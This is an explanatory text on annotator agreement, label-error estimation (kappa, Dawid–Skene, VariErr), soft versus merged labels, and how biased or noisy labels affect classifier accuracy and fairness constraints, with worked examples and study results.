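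Suppose that only 30 of the posts are truly toxic and that all 30 are among the 48. Then 18 of the posts that both annotators flagged are harmless. Each annotator flagged 20 of the 70 harmless posts, so each annotator's false-alarm rate, e0, is 29%. Even if the team settles the four disputed posts correctly, 18 wrong labels remain. Kappa is 0.92 however many of the 48 posts are toxic, because the formula compares the annotators only with each other.

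Kappa can also be low when annotators rarely disagree. If each annotator flags 4 posts out of 100 and 2 of those posts are the same, they again agree on 96%, but chance agreement is now 92.3% and kappa falls to 0.48. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for building and testing question-answering systems, gives real examples. Two annotators disagreed on one answer out of 30, and their weighted kappa, a version for graded ratings, was 0.79. In two other experiments they gave every answer the top rating, and kappa was undefined because the formula divided zero by zero. A kappa from a dataset in which toxic posts are rare is therefore hard to compare with one from a balanced dataset.

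### Estimating error rates from agreement

If annotators make their mistakes independently, agreement does reveal how often they are wrong. Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotators Disagree*, derive error rates from agreement under several assumptions. All annotators have the same error rates, they confuse any two classes equally often in both directions, and they are right more than half the time. The team also needs to know how common each class is. Most importantly, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's answer carries no information about another's:

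P(a, b | Y*) = P(a | Y*) × P(b | Y*)

If there are two classes and each annotator has an error rate of e, two such annotators agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², because they are either both right or both wrong. Agreement of 96% then implies an error rate of about 2%. In the example above, each annotator was wrong on 20% of the posts. The estimate is ten times too low because their mistakes were not independent. They wrongly flagged 18 of the same posts, whereas independent annotators with the same rate of false alarms would have had about 6 in common.

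Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, allowed annotators to differ in skill. They were working on patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method is still the standard alternative to majority voting, and it works in four steps:

1. Give every case a provisional label based on the votes. If three of five annotators flagged a post, count it as 60% toxic.
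2. Treat the provisional labels as true. Work out how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to cases of each class.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every case. For class k, this probability is proportional to πₖ × ∏ₘ P(label given by annotator m | Y* = k), where πₖ is the share of cases in class k and the product runs over the annotators.
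4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose half of all posts are toxic. Two weak annotators each flag 60% of toxic posts and 40% of harmless ones, while a strong annotator flags 95% of toxic posts and 5% of harmless ones. If both weak annotators flag a post and the strong one doesn't, a majority vote labels it toxic. But Step 3 gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.009 for toxic and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076 for harmless, so the probability that the post is toxic is only 11%.

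This weighting can help a good deal. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert annotators, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per case, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 94.4%. Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when the annotators' error rates differed between the two classes, which majority voting can't account for.

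### When annotators share a mistake

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators' errors are independent given the true label. If annotators share a bias, the algorithm counts each repetition of the same mistake as independent evidence.

In another example with 100 posts, 30 are toxic, 18 are harmless posts in a minority dialect, and 52 are other harmless posts. Five annotators misread the dialect and, apart from rare slips, flag the same 48 posts. A sixth annotator knows the dialect and flags only the 30 toxic ones. The votes in step 1 make all 48 posts look toxic. In step 2, the five annotators therefore appear almost perfect, while the sixth appears to have missed 18 of 48 toxic posts, an error rate of 37.5%. Step 3 gives less weight to the sixth annotator's judgments that a post is harmless. The procedure ends up assigning 18 wrong labels with high confidence and ranking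 the best annotator last. In the dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues, extra information about the speaker changed the labels, which suggests that this kind of shared misreading can occur in practice.

Adding annotators helps only under certain conditions. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulated annotators who labelled cases from two groups of people, and combined their labels by majority vote. When most annotators were right more often than wrong, the gap between the groups in the share of positive labels approached its true size as the number of annotators grew. But with fewer than 15 annotators, majority voting exaggerated the gap, and most datasets have far fewer than 15 per case. When most annotators were wrong more often than right, adding more of them did not bring the gap to its true size.

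Shared errors are a pressing problem when language models are used as annotators. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared the labels that seven human and AI raters gave to 90 items. The human raters had a kappa of 0.17 with each other. Two frontier models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 and gave identical labels to 67 items. The models may have applied the categories more consistently than the people did, or they may have had the same habits of reading. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the paper concludes that no judge can be validated against human labels this inconsistent. In either case, Dawid–Skene would probably rate the models as the reliable annotators if it combined the votes of several such models with those of a few people.

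With only two annotators and two classes, the votes supply three independent numbers, but the Dawid–Skene model has five unknowns: the share of positives and two error rates for each annotator. Many different sets of error rates therefore fit the votes equally well, and the choice among them depends largely on outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the labels of two language models, assuming that their errors were independent. It took its starting values from 400 gold labels made by people and built in a presumption that each model is usually right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between AI judges' votes directly instead of assuming independent errors.

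### Disagreement that is not error

All of these methods assume that each case has one true label and that an annotator who departs from it has made a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this often doesn't hold for language. People agree on whether a photograph contains a bird, but they may not agree on whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone is asked if everything is OK. Plank calls such plausible differences "human label variation" and reserves "error" for things like slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right.

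Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a premise and judge a second statement. They choose "entailment" if the statement follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" if it does neither. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, collected at least ten new annotations for each of 122 items and asked the annotators for their reasons. They included 12 items on which five earlier annotators had been unanimous, intending to catch careless workers. The unanimous label was still the most common for each of these items, but annotators also chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons for them. In one item, the premise is that wax models are on display in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people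 come to see them. All five original annotators had chosen "neutral". In the new annotations, "neutral" got 73% of the weight and "entailment" 23%, and one annotator explained that museums generally attract many people.

Annotators can also read an item differently and choose the same label, which would count as full agreement in kappa. Another speaker in the dataset is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the statement to label is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose "contradiction" because the speaker had complained about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer.

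### VariErr: asking annotators to check themselves

Annotators can disagree because someone made a mistake or because they read the item differently, and it's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the annotators' own reasons to distinguish the two. Four annotators, all trained in linguistics, labelled 500 inference items and wrote a sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the pairs, including their own, without seeing who had written them, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

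In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per piece to distribute preprinted advertising, and the statement is that newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the premise gives no maximum price, and they later stood by that reasoning. Another chose "contradiction" because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later rejected that reasoning, so "contradiction" counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

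Before the annotators checked their own labels, the items had 878 distinct labels in total, counting each label once per item. The self-checks removed 129 of these (15%), and agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two annotators. Keeping only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised agreement to 0.69. The items still had 1.5 labels each on average after the self-checks, so much of the disagreement was not error by the annotators' own standards. These figures don't apply to inference data in general, because all the items came from a collection of cases on which people had already disagreed.

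Labels with fewer votes were somewhat more likely to be errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from fewest votes to most and measured how well this put the errors at the top. Average precision was 41% with the four annotators' votes and 33% with votes from 100 crowdworkers, compared with 15% for a random order and 100% for a perfect ranking. The researchers take the higher score as evidence that a few trained annotators are better than a large crowd, but the four annotators also decided what counted as an error, which gave their votes an advantage.

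Another limitation of the definition is that VariErr can find mistakes that annotators recognise on reflection, but not a bias they still hold. An annotator who misreads a dialect will probably misread it again months later and confirm the label. If the other annotators share the misreading, they will confirm it too.

Annotators have lasting habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that kappa between pairs of VariErr annotators ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, and that one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the rest. They trained a classifier to identify who had written a set of labels and explanations. It was right 57% of the time from a single annotation and 96% of the time when 50 annotations were averaged, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier probably relied partly on writing style, since the annotators' explanations differed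 in length and wording. A stable habit may also reflect either a considered view or a constant error.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a task has one shared truth or several personal ones. The test takes judgments like those in VariErr's second round and splits their variation into parts due to the item, the person who labelled it, the person judging the label, and the pairing of those two people. If items account for most of the variation, some cases are hard for everyone and a single truth is plausible. If labellers and pairings account for most of it, some people consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject that of others, which suggests several coherent points of view.

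In VariErr, the apparent source of label errors depends on how an error is defined. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between annotators, so errors appear to come mainly from hard items. When they instead counted labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected, the variance was close to zero between items and 1.41 between annotators, so errors appear to come from some annotators being less consistent or more self-critical than others. VariErr had only four annotators, which is too few to estimate precisely how much annotators in general differ.

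### One label or the full distribution

Teams that want to keep the variation can use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each class. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, its soft label is 0.6, while a majority vote would record 1. Plank asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels separately and to test models against the full distribution as well as the winning class. She also warns against the common practice of deleting cases with low agreement, which wastes data and can make models worse. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) similarly argues that Dawid–Skene suits disagreement caused by error but removes the information soft labels are meant to preserve.

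The case for a single label is strongest when annotators apply a rule. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes labellers who decide whether a post breaks a written policy on bullying. Experts on the policy supply the correct answer, and the system's developers measure each labeller's false positives and false negatives against it. A labeller who finds a post harmless but sees that it breaks the policy should still mark it as a violation. If a soft label gave weight to labellers who had misread the policy, the model would learn their mistakes. This argument supports using an expert's ruling rather than a majority vote, since most of the labellers may have misread the policy in the same way.

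A website can decide whether to hide a comment without merging the annotators' labels for training, though the need to decide is a common argument for merging them. A model trained on soft labels can predict that 60% of readers would find a comment toxic, and the website can decide whether 60% is enough to hide it. The website then has to say openly how many objections it takes to remove a comment. With majority voting, the threshold is half of whoever did the annotation, often without anyone having chosen it.

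Soft labels preserve mistakes as well as differences of view. In VariErr, the annotators later rejected 15% of the distinct labels. Soft labels also depend on who the annotators are, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so a soft label of 0.6 from one group might be 0.3 from another. If every annotator misreads a dialect, the soft label assigns 1.0 to the wrong class, the same error as the majority vote. Nobody can recover individual votes from a merged label, so the practical course is to store every vote with an anonymous annotator ID, and to merge votes only for a stated purpose and by a stated rule.

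### What unmerged labels did to fairness

In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (October 2025), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues tested whether keeping minority views makes a model fairer to minorities, as might be expected. They trained two language models, RoBERTa and OLMo 2, on majority votes and with four methods that use the unmerged labels. These methods included soft labelling and repeated labelling, which enters a case in the training data once for each annotation.

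The researchers used two datasets. In one, three crowdworkers had judged whether each social media post was offensive, and the groups were the people the posts were about. The other contained about 11,000 requests for legal help, which an average of 5.5 lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law, and the groups were the people seeking help, such as older people or those on low incomes. For each class and group, the fairness score compares the model's performance on cases from the group with its performance on the rest, dividing the lower by the higher. If the model scores 0.60 on cases from a group and 0.75 on the rest, its fairness for that group is 0.8.

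On the legal requests, the unmerged labels, which keep minority annotations, improved both overall performance and fairness, with statistically significant gains in six of the eight combinations of model and method. On the social media posts, they also improved performance significantly in six of the eight combinations, but fairness changed significantly in only one.

The result also depended on how the researchers averaged fairness over groups and classes. They tried thousands of random weightings. For most combinations, majority voting was no fairer than the alternative in over 70% of the weightings and fairer in the rest. When the average gave priority to the groups with the lowest scores, which many people would say a fairness measure should protect, majority voting was fairer about half the time.

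Kurniawan and colleagues gave extra weight to labels that few lawyers had chosen, to find out where the gains on the legal requests came from. Fairness rose with the weight and then levelled off. They suggest that lawyers with rare specialities recognise problems that others miss, and that certain groups have those problems more often. If so, the minority labels helped because they contained expert knowledge, and the same gain might not appear when annotators differ for other reasons. Some comparisons also used few cases, such as those for one group, which used 29 cases from the group and 8 from outside it.

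The study measured performance against the distribution of the annotators' labels. By this measure, a model is fair if it reproduces the annotators' views equally well for each group. If the annotators shared a bias against one group, a model that copied the bias accurately could still receive a high score.

### How many raters an evaluation needs

Datasets often have three to five labels per case. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) write in *Forest vs Tree* that this practice comes from research on training data, and that researchers have carried it over to evaluation without checking that three to five labels are enough. They simulated comparisons between two models to find out how many labels a test needs to reliably identify the better one. One model gave answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and the other gave answers with some added noise.

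*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure for every dataset tested, and that the cheapest design almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty advise usually spending on more items to measure how often a model matches the majority, and on more raters per item to measure whether it reflects the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) likewise reports that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. These findings concern whether a second test would give the same result. If the raters share a bias, adding more of them makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

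Fewer raters can be enough for a simpler purpose. In *SHOE* (2026), five people rated the similarity of each of 500 pairs of descriptions from 0 to 4. Ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the average of five has a standard error of about 0.76/√5, or 0.34. That is precise enough to separate clearly similar pairs from clearly different ones. A soft label needs more raters because it has to capture how much people differ as well as their average. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation*, three annotators per item gave 81% of the achievable result on a measure of how closely a model matches the distribution of human answers, but 51% on a measure of whether the model is uncertain about the same items as people are. Reaching 89% on the second measure took 20 annotators per item.

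The 2025 simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, one rater labels many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this and finds that tests need more labels than the earlier method implied. In a dataset of social media comments where the same raters had labelled batches of 20, the number needed to compare two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The calculation requires an identifier for each rater, which many published datasets leave out.

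A design that works for comparing two models may not suit a fairness audit. In a dataset of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the smallest test that could adequately measure how well a model matched the range of opinion used 1,000 labels, from 100 raters on each of ten conversations. Ten conversations are far too few to compare a model's errors across groups of people.

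## What a classifier learns from wrong labels

A training algorithm has only the observed labels to work with. For a case with features x, such as the words of a comment, a flexible model with enough training data learns a score close to P(Y=1 | x), the share of such cases that carry a positive label. Its users want P(Y*=1 | x), the share that are truly positive. The label error rates e1 (missed positives) and e0 (false alarms) relate these two probabilities.

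### From true probabilities to learned ones

A case can get a positive label in two ways. Either it is truly positive and the annotators recognised it, or it is truly negative and they made a mistake. Adding the two gives

P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | Y*=1, x) P(Y*=1 | x) + P(Y=1 | Y*=0, x) P(Y*=0 | x).

If the error rates depend only on the true class and not on x, this becomes

P(Y=1 | x) = (1 − e1) P(Y*=1 | x) + e0 (1 − P(Y*=1 | x)).

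If p is P(Y*=1 | x), the right-hand side is e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes the learned probability as a scaled and shifted version of the true one. With e1 = 20% and e0 = 3%, a comment that is certainly toxic gets a score of 0.80, a certainly harmless one gets 0.03, and one with a 50% chance of being toxic gets 0.415.

The most accurate possible rule, which *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) and other works call the Bayes classifier, predicts the positive class when p is at least 0.5. A model that applies the same threshold to the learned score predicts it when e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p is at least 0.5. As long as e0 + e1 is below 1, that means

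p ≥ (0.5 − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1).

If both error rates equal e, and e is below one half, the right-hand side is (0.5 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is exactly 0.5. The errors pull all scores towards the middle, but no score crosses the threshold. One-sided errors do move the threshold:

| Missed positives (e1) | False alarms (e0) | The model flags a comment if its true probability of toxicity is at least |
|---|---|---|
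| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 0 | 71% |
| 0 | 25% | 33% |
| 60% | 0 | (it flags nothing) |

The row with 25% false alarms matches the earlier example, in which annotators marked a quarter of the harmless comments in a minority dialect as toxic. A filter that can recognise the dialect will flag a comment written in it once the chance that it is actually toxic reaches 33%, compared with 50% for any other comment.

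Errors that depend only on the class do not change the order of the scores, because the learned score rises whenever p rises. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study in particle astronomy, concludes that the only difficulty left is finding the right threshold. If exactly half of all cases are truly positive, a case with p = 0.5 has a learned score equal to the overall share of positive labels, so the threshold can be read from the data. But *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that this balanced two-class problem is the only one a learner can solve without knowing the error rates.

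### Errors that depend on class, group or case

When error rates differ between groups, the formula holds within each group with that group's own rates. The scores then rank people correctly within each group but can rank them wrongly across groups. Suppose annotators miss 30% of the positives in group B and none in group A. A person in group B with a true probability of 60% gets a score of 0.42, below a person in group A with a true probability of 45%. No single threshold can fix this, but separate thresholds for the two groups could.

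Error rates can also depend on the individual case. For example, annotators make more mistakes on borderline mammograms than on clear ones, and Jackson and colleagues consider records whose error rate depends on the record's age. The rates e1 and e0 then become functions of x. If the two rates are equal to each other and below one half at every x, decisions at the 0.5 threshold don't change, but the order of scores may. A case with p = 0.9 and an error rate of 40% scores 0.58, while one with p = 0.7 and an error rate of 10% scores 0.66. If errors in one direction outnumber errors in the other by enough for some kind of case, the model learns the wrong class for it, and more data with the same errors will not help.

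*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, any learning method leaves some excess error in proportion to the level of label error. *Label Noise* (2024) shows that training as if all the labels were correct comes close to the best possible worst-case performance. Someone who knows nothing about the label errors can therefore do little better in the worst case than ignore them, but the errors can still make the classifier less accurate.

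### Memorising wrong labels

The formula describes a model that averages over many similar cases. A large neural network has so many adjustable parameters that it can also memorise its training labels, fitting each one separately. It can then match them perfectly, however many are wrong.

Networks usually learn the general pattern before they fit wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves this for a small network and artificial data. Each case has one part that depends on its true class and another that is random. In the first stage of training, the network learns the class-dependent part, fits all the correctly labelled cases and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. In the second stage, it fits many of the wrong labels by memorising the random parts of those cases. On new cases whose random parts resemble those in the training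 data, its error rate is then at least half the smaller of the two label error rates. Stopping training after the first stage avoids this damage.

Classifiers also memorise mistakes made by real annotators. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained image classifiers on data with artificial errors and on CIFAR-10N, which contains human annotators' errors. They calculated how each training image would change the network's last layer, and measured how varied these changes were. The variety grew while the network memorised wrong labels and shrank once it had fitted them. On CIFAR-10N, about 94 of the 100 images that contributed most to the variety at its peak had wrong labels.

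A model can memorise wrong labels and still predict new cases well. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on arithmetic that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 of training, the models gave the correct answer to nearly all of these mislabelled sums, although they had never seen it. They later memorised the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

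In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks reversed the usual order and fitted wrong labels before correct ones when every training step used the whole dataset. The gap was larger when wrong labels were rarer. Stopping training early is therefore not a safe remedy in every set-up.

A network has to memorise wrong labels only when the errors follow no pattern. If annotators routinely mark harmless comments in one dialect as toxic, the link between the dialect and the label "toxic" is a general pattern in the data. The network can learn it as early as any other pattern and apply it to new comments.

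### Label bias compared with missing data

A common explanation for unfair models is that their training data contain too few people from some group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared this explanation with label bias on five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In one set of experiments they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training cases. In another they kept the cases but changed the same shares of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data alone, repeated each experiment ten times, and measured how far the group's true positive rate fell below that of the advantaged group:

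| Data and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income (Adult), by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Employment (Folktables), by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Reoffending (Compas), by ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

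In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels did as much damage as removing every woman. Changing all of a group's positive labels widened the gap significantly in six of the eight combinations of dataset and group, while removing the whole group widened it significantly in two and narrowed it in one.

The models did not receive the group as an input, so the damage depended on how well other features revealed the group. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the group and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.93 for the income and chest X-ray data, but about 0.69 for Compas and 0.68 for Folktables, where even changing all the labels had no significant effect on the gap. In Folktables, the true positive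 rates of both groups fell together. A model that cannot distinguish two groups learns an average of their labels, so errors in one group's labels harm both.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, the group may be better off if developers leave it out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight combinations, but only one of these differences was larger than its standard deviation, so the evidence is weak. The experiments treat the original labels as true, although the reoffending records may also have label bias.

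### Group size and the choice of threshold

In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the affected group. They used about 192,000 mammograms that radiologists had sorted into four categories of breast density, from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and trained a network to tell A and B from C and D. They grouped the images by scanner maker, which a network could identify perfectly from the images. For one maker at a time, they changed the labels to "not dense" on all images from 30% of the patients in category C. For comparison, they did the same to a random third of all images, which no network could tell from the rest.

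A network produces scores, so the team also had to choose a threshold. They set it to give a false positive rate of 10% on a separate validation set, first with correct validation labels and then with labels containing the same errors as the training data. The final test used the correct labels:

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | True positive rate in that group without label errors | With errors, threshold from correct labels | With errors, threshold from wrong labels |
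|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When the errors affected a small group, the network learned to give that group's dense images lower scores, while the scores of other images stayed almost the same. The threshold depended mainly on Hologic images, so it was too high for the small group even when the validation labels were correct.

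When the errors affected Hologic, the scores shifted for nearly all images. A threshold chosen using correct labels compensated for the shift, as expected from the formula when errors change the scores much more than their order. A threshold chosen using wrong labels made the results far worse, because the network still gave high scores to many of the dense images labelled "not dense", which then counted as false positives. Keeping the apparent false positive rate at 10% meant raising the threshold until the network missed nearly half of the dense Hologic images. The true positive rates for the other two makers also fell, to 0.844 and 0.828.

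A few correct labels can therefore be more useful in the validation set than in the training set, but mainly when the errors affect most of the data or a group the model cannot recognise. Stanley and colleagues tested only one error rate, with errors in one direction, and scanner makers are easier for a model to recognise than many groups of people.

### Random and biased errors across many models

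The benchmark *Fault Lines* covers a wider range of models. Jackson and colleagues trained 22 kinds of classifier on 15 tabular datasets from areas such as health, credit and employment. They first changed labels at random at rates from 5% to 50%. The strongest models barely lost accuracy. The accuracy of CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 85.1% with the original labels to an average of 83.6% at the 30% and 40% rates. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a simpler model, fell from 83.4% to 78.1%. Performance fell significantly only at 50%, where 1 − e0 − e1 is zero and the labels carry no information about the true class.

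However, accuracy overstates how well the models held up. CatBoost's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 84.0% to 78.8%. In theory, errors of this kind leave the order of scores intact if the data is unlimited, but they make that order harder to learn from a finite dataset.

Jackson and colleagues then changed 30% of the labels within one subgroup, mostly in one direction. This affected only about 7% of all labels, yet the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, fell by 4.4% on average. On the hypertension data, biased errors reduced CatBoost's accuracy more than random errors did at the same overall rate. The gap in true positive rates between groups grew by 0.216 on average.

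Such damage may not show up in the usual performance figures. In the unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97% whether or not the training labels contained biased errors, but for logistic regression, a simple linear model, the disparity in true positive rates grew from about 0.16 to as much as 0.79. Accuracy is a poor guide here because fewer than 4% of the people in the data are unemployed, so a model that called everyone employed would also be right about 97% of the time.

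Label errors that don't depend on group can still widen a disparity if the positive class is more common in some groups than in others. With 30% random errors in data on US colleges, the support vector machine's disparity in equalized odds between the veteran and non-veteran groups nearly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.124. In data on hospital readmissions, random errors slightly reduced the disparity.

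Biased errors hurt every family of models. FT Transformer, a neural network for tables, lost a third less AUC on average than the tree-based XGBoost, but its accuracy varied about three times as much between training settings, so developers would need reliable validation labels to find the good settings.

### Forcing equal rates on wrong labels

Developers can try to prevent disparities with a fairness constraint, which restricts training to models that treat the groups equally by some measure. Equal opportunity, for example, requires equal true positive rates. The algorithm then picks the most accurate model that meets the constraint, but it calculates both accuracy and fairness from the observed labels.

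*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Group A has 400 people, all with correct labels, and group B has 600, with a quarter of the labels wrong in each direction. Each person has two yes-or-no features, and group membership is not an input to the classifier.

| Features | Group A: true class | Group A: labelled positive / negative | Group B: true class | Group B: labelled positive / negative | Prediction under the constraint |
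|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | negative | 0 / 100 | negative | 75 / 225 | negative |
| 0, 1 | negative | 0 / 100 | positive | 75 / 25 | positive |
| 1, 0 | positive | 100 / 0 | positive | 75 / 25 | negative |
| 1, 1 | positive | 100 / 0 | positive | 75 / 25 | positive |

On the observed labels, the constrained classifier finds 100 of the 200 positives in group A and 150 of the 300 in group B. Both rates are 1/2, so it looks fair. On the true labels, it still finds 100 of the 200 positives in group A, but it finds 200 of the 300 in group B, so the true rates are 1/2 and 2/3.

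Without the constraint, the most accurate classifier on these labels would predict "positive" for the last two rows. Its true positive rates would be 1 in group A and 2/3 in group B. The constraint halves the true disparity, from 1/3 to 1/6, but only by lowering accuracy in group A from 100% to 50%. In group B, the classifier is correct for 500 of 600 people with or without the constraint.

A classifier with the group as an input would do much better. The label error rate in group B is symmetric and below one half, so most labels in every row are right, and the classifier could learn everyone's true class. But the constraint would rule out this perfect classifier, because its true positive rate on the observed labels is 1 in group A and only 225/300, or 3/4, in group B.

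### When equal odds carries over to the true labels

Wang and colleagues prove that a constraint can even make a classifier useless. In their first theorem, two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has symmetric errors. If the classifier treats the groups alike, its actual true and false positive rates are the same in both. But in the group with errors, some people with positive labels are truly negative, so the measured true positive rate is an average of the actual true and false positive rates. This average can equal the other group's true positive rate only if the classifier flags truly positive and truly negative people equally often.

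Their second and third theorems concern equalized odds, which covers both true and false positive rates. If e1 and e0 are the same in every group, the second theorem says that equalized odds on the observed labels carries over to the true ones. If the error rates differ, the third says that it does not, unless the classifier is no better than chance on the observed labels. It gives the true disparity as

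|TPR_A − TPR_B| = |e1_A − e1_B| × |observed TPR − observed FPR|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The same formula with e0 gives the disparity in false positive rates.

Both theorems assume that, among people with the same observed label, the prediction is unrelated to the true label. A useful classifier will usually violate this assumption, because someone who is truly positive but labeled negative still has the features of a positive. The data in the table above also violate it, so the equation behind the theorems gives group B a true positive rate of 5/12 instead of 2/3. This error changes which group appears to do better.

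Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a relation that requires only that errors are random within each class and group:

observed TPR = P(Y*=1 | Y=1) × true TPR + P(Y*=0 | Y=1) × true FPR.

For group B this gives 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the rate in the example. The two weights depend on both the error rates and how common true positives are. Equal error rates are therefore not enough for equalized odds to carry over, and the groups should also have the same share of true positives.

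Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B are truly positive. A classifier can then have a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups when measured against these labels. Its actual rates would be 60% and 10% in group A, but 84% and 16% in group B.

The third theorem's main conclusion is that when the groups' error rates differ, no classifier that is better than chance can satisfy equalized odds on both sets of labels. Without the strong assumption, this conclusion still holds if the groups have equal shares of true positives, but the formula for the size of the disparity does not.

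Wang and colleagues also tested a constraint requiring equal true positive rates, using the Adult income data with 30% of women's labels flipped in both directions. The constraint cut the disparity from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points. But men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 73%, although their labels were correct. The reported rates imply that about 69% of men belong to the positive class, so classifying every man as positive would have been almost as accurate.

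*Fault Lines* also included models with fairness constraints, and Jackson and colleagues gave these models prior information about the kind of error. Biased errors still increased one model's disparity in true positive rates by 169%. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag equal shares of each group, was generally more stable than equalized odds, likely in part because checking it doesn't require labels.

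### When a constraint undoes the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can also remove the effect of label bias completely. In their model, group A has correct labels. In group B, annotators relabel each true positive as negative with probability ν, as a prejudiced hiring manager might, but never mark a negative as positive. The best possible classifier is wrong about a share η of people in both groups and flags the same share of each, so true positives are equally common in both. If r is group B's share of the population, their condition for this kind of bias simplifies to

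2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

When this condition holds and training data are plentiful, the most accurate classifier on the wrong labels, among those that satisfy equal opportunity, is also the best possible classifier on the true labels.

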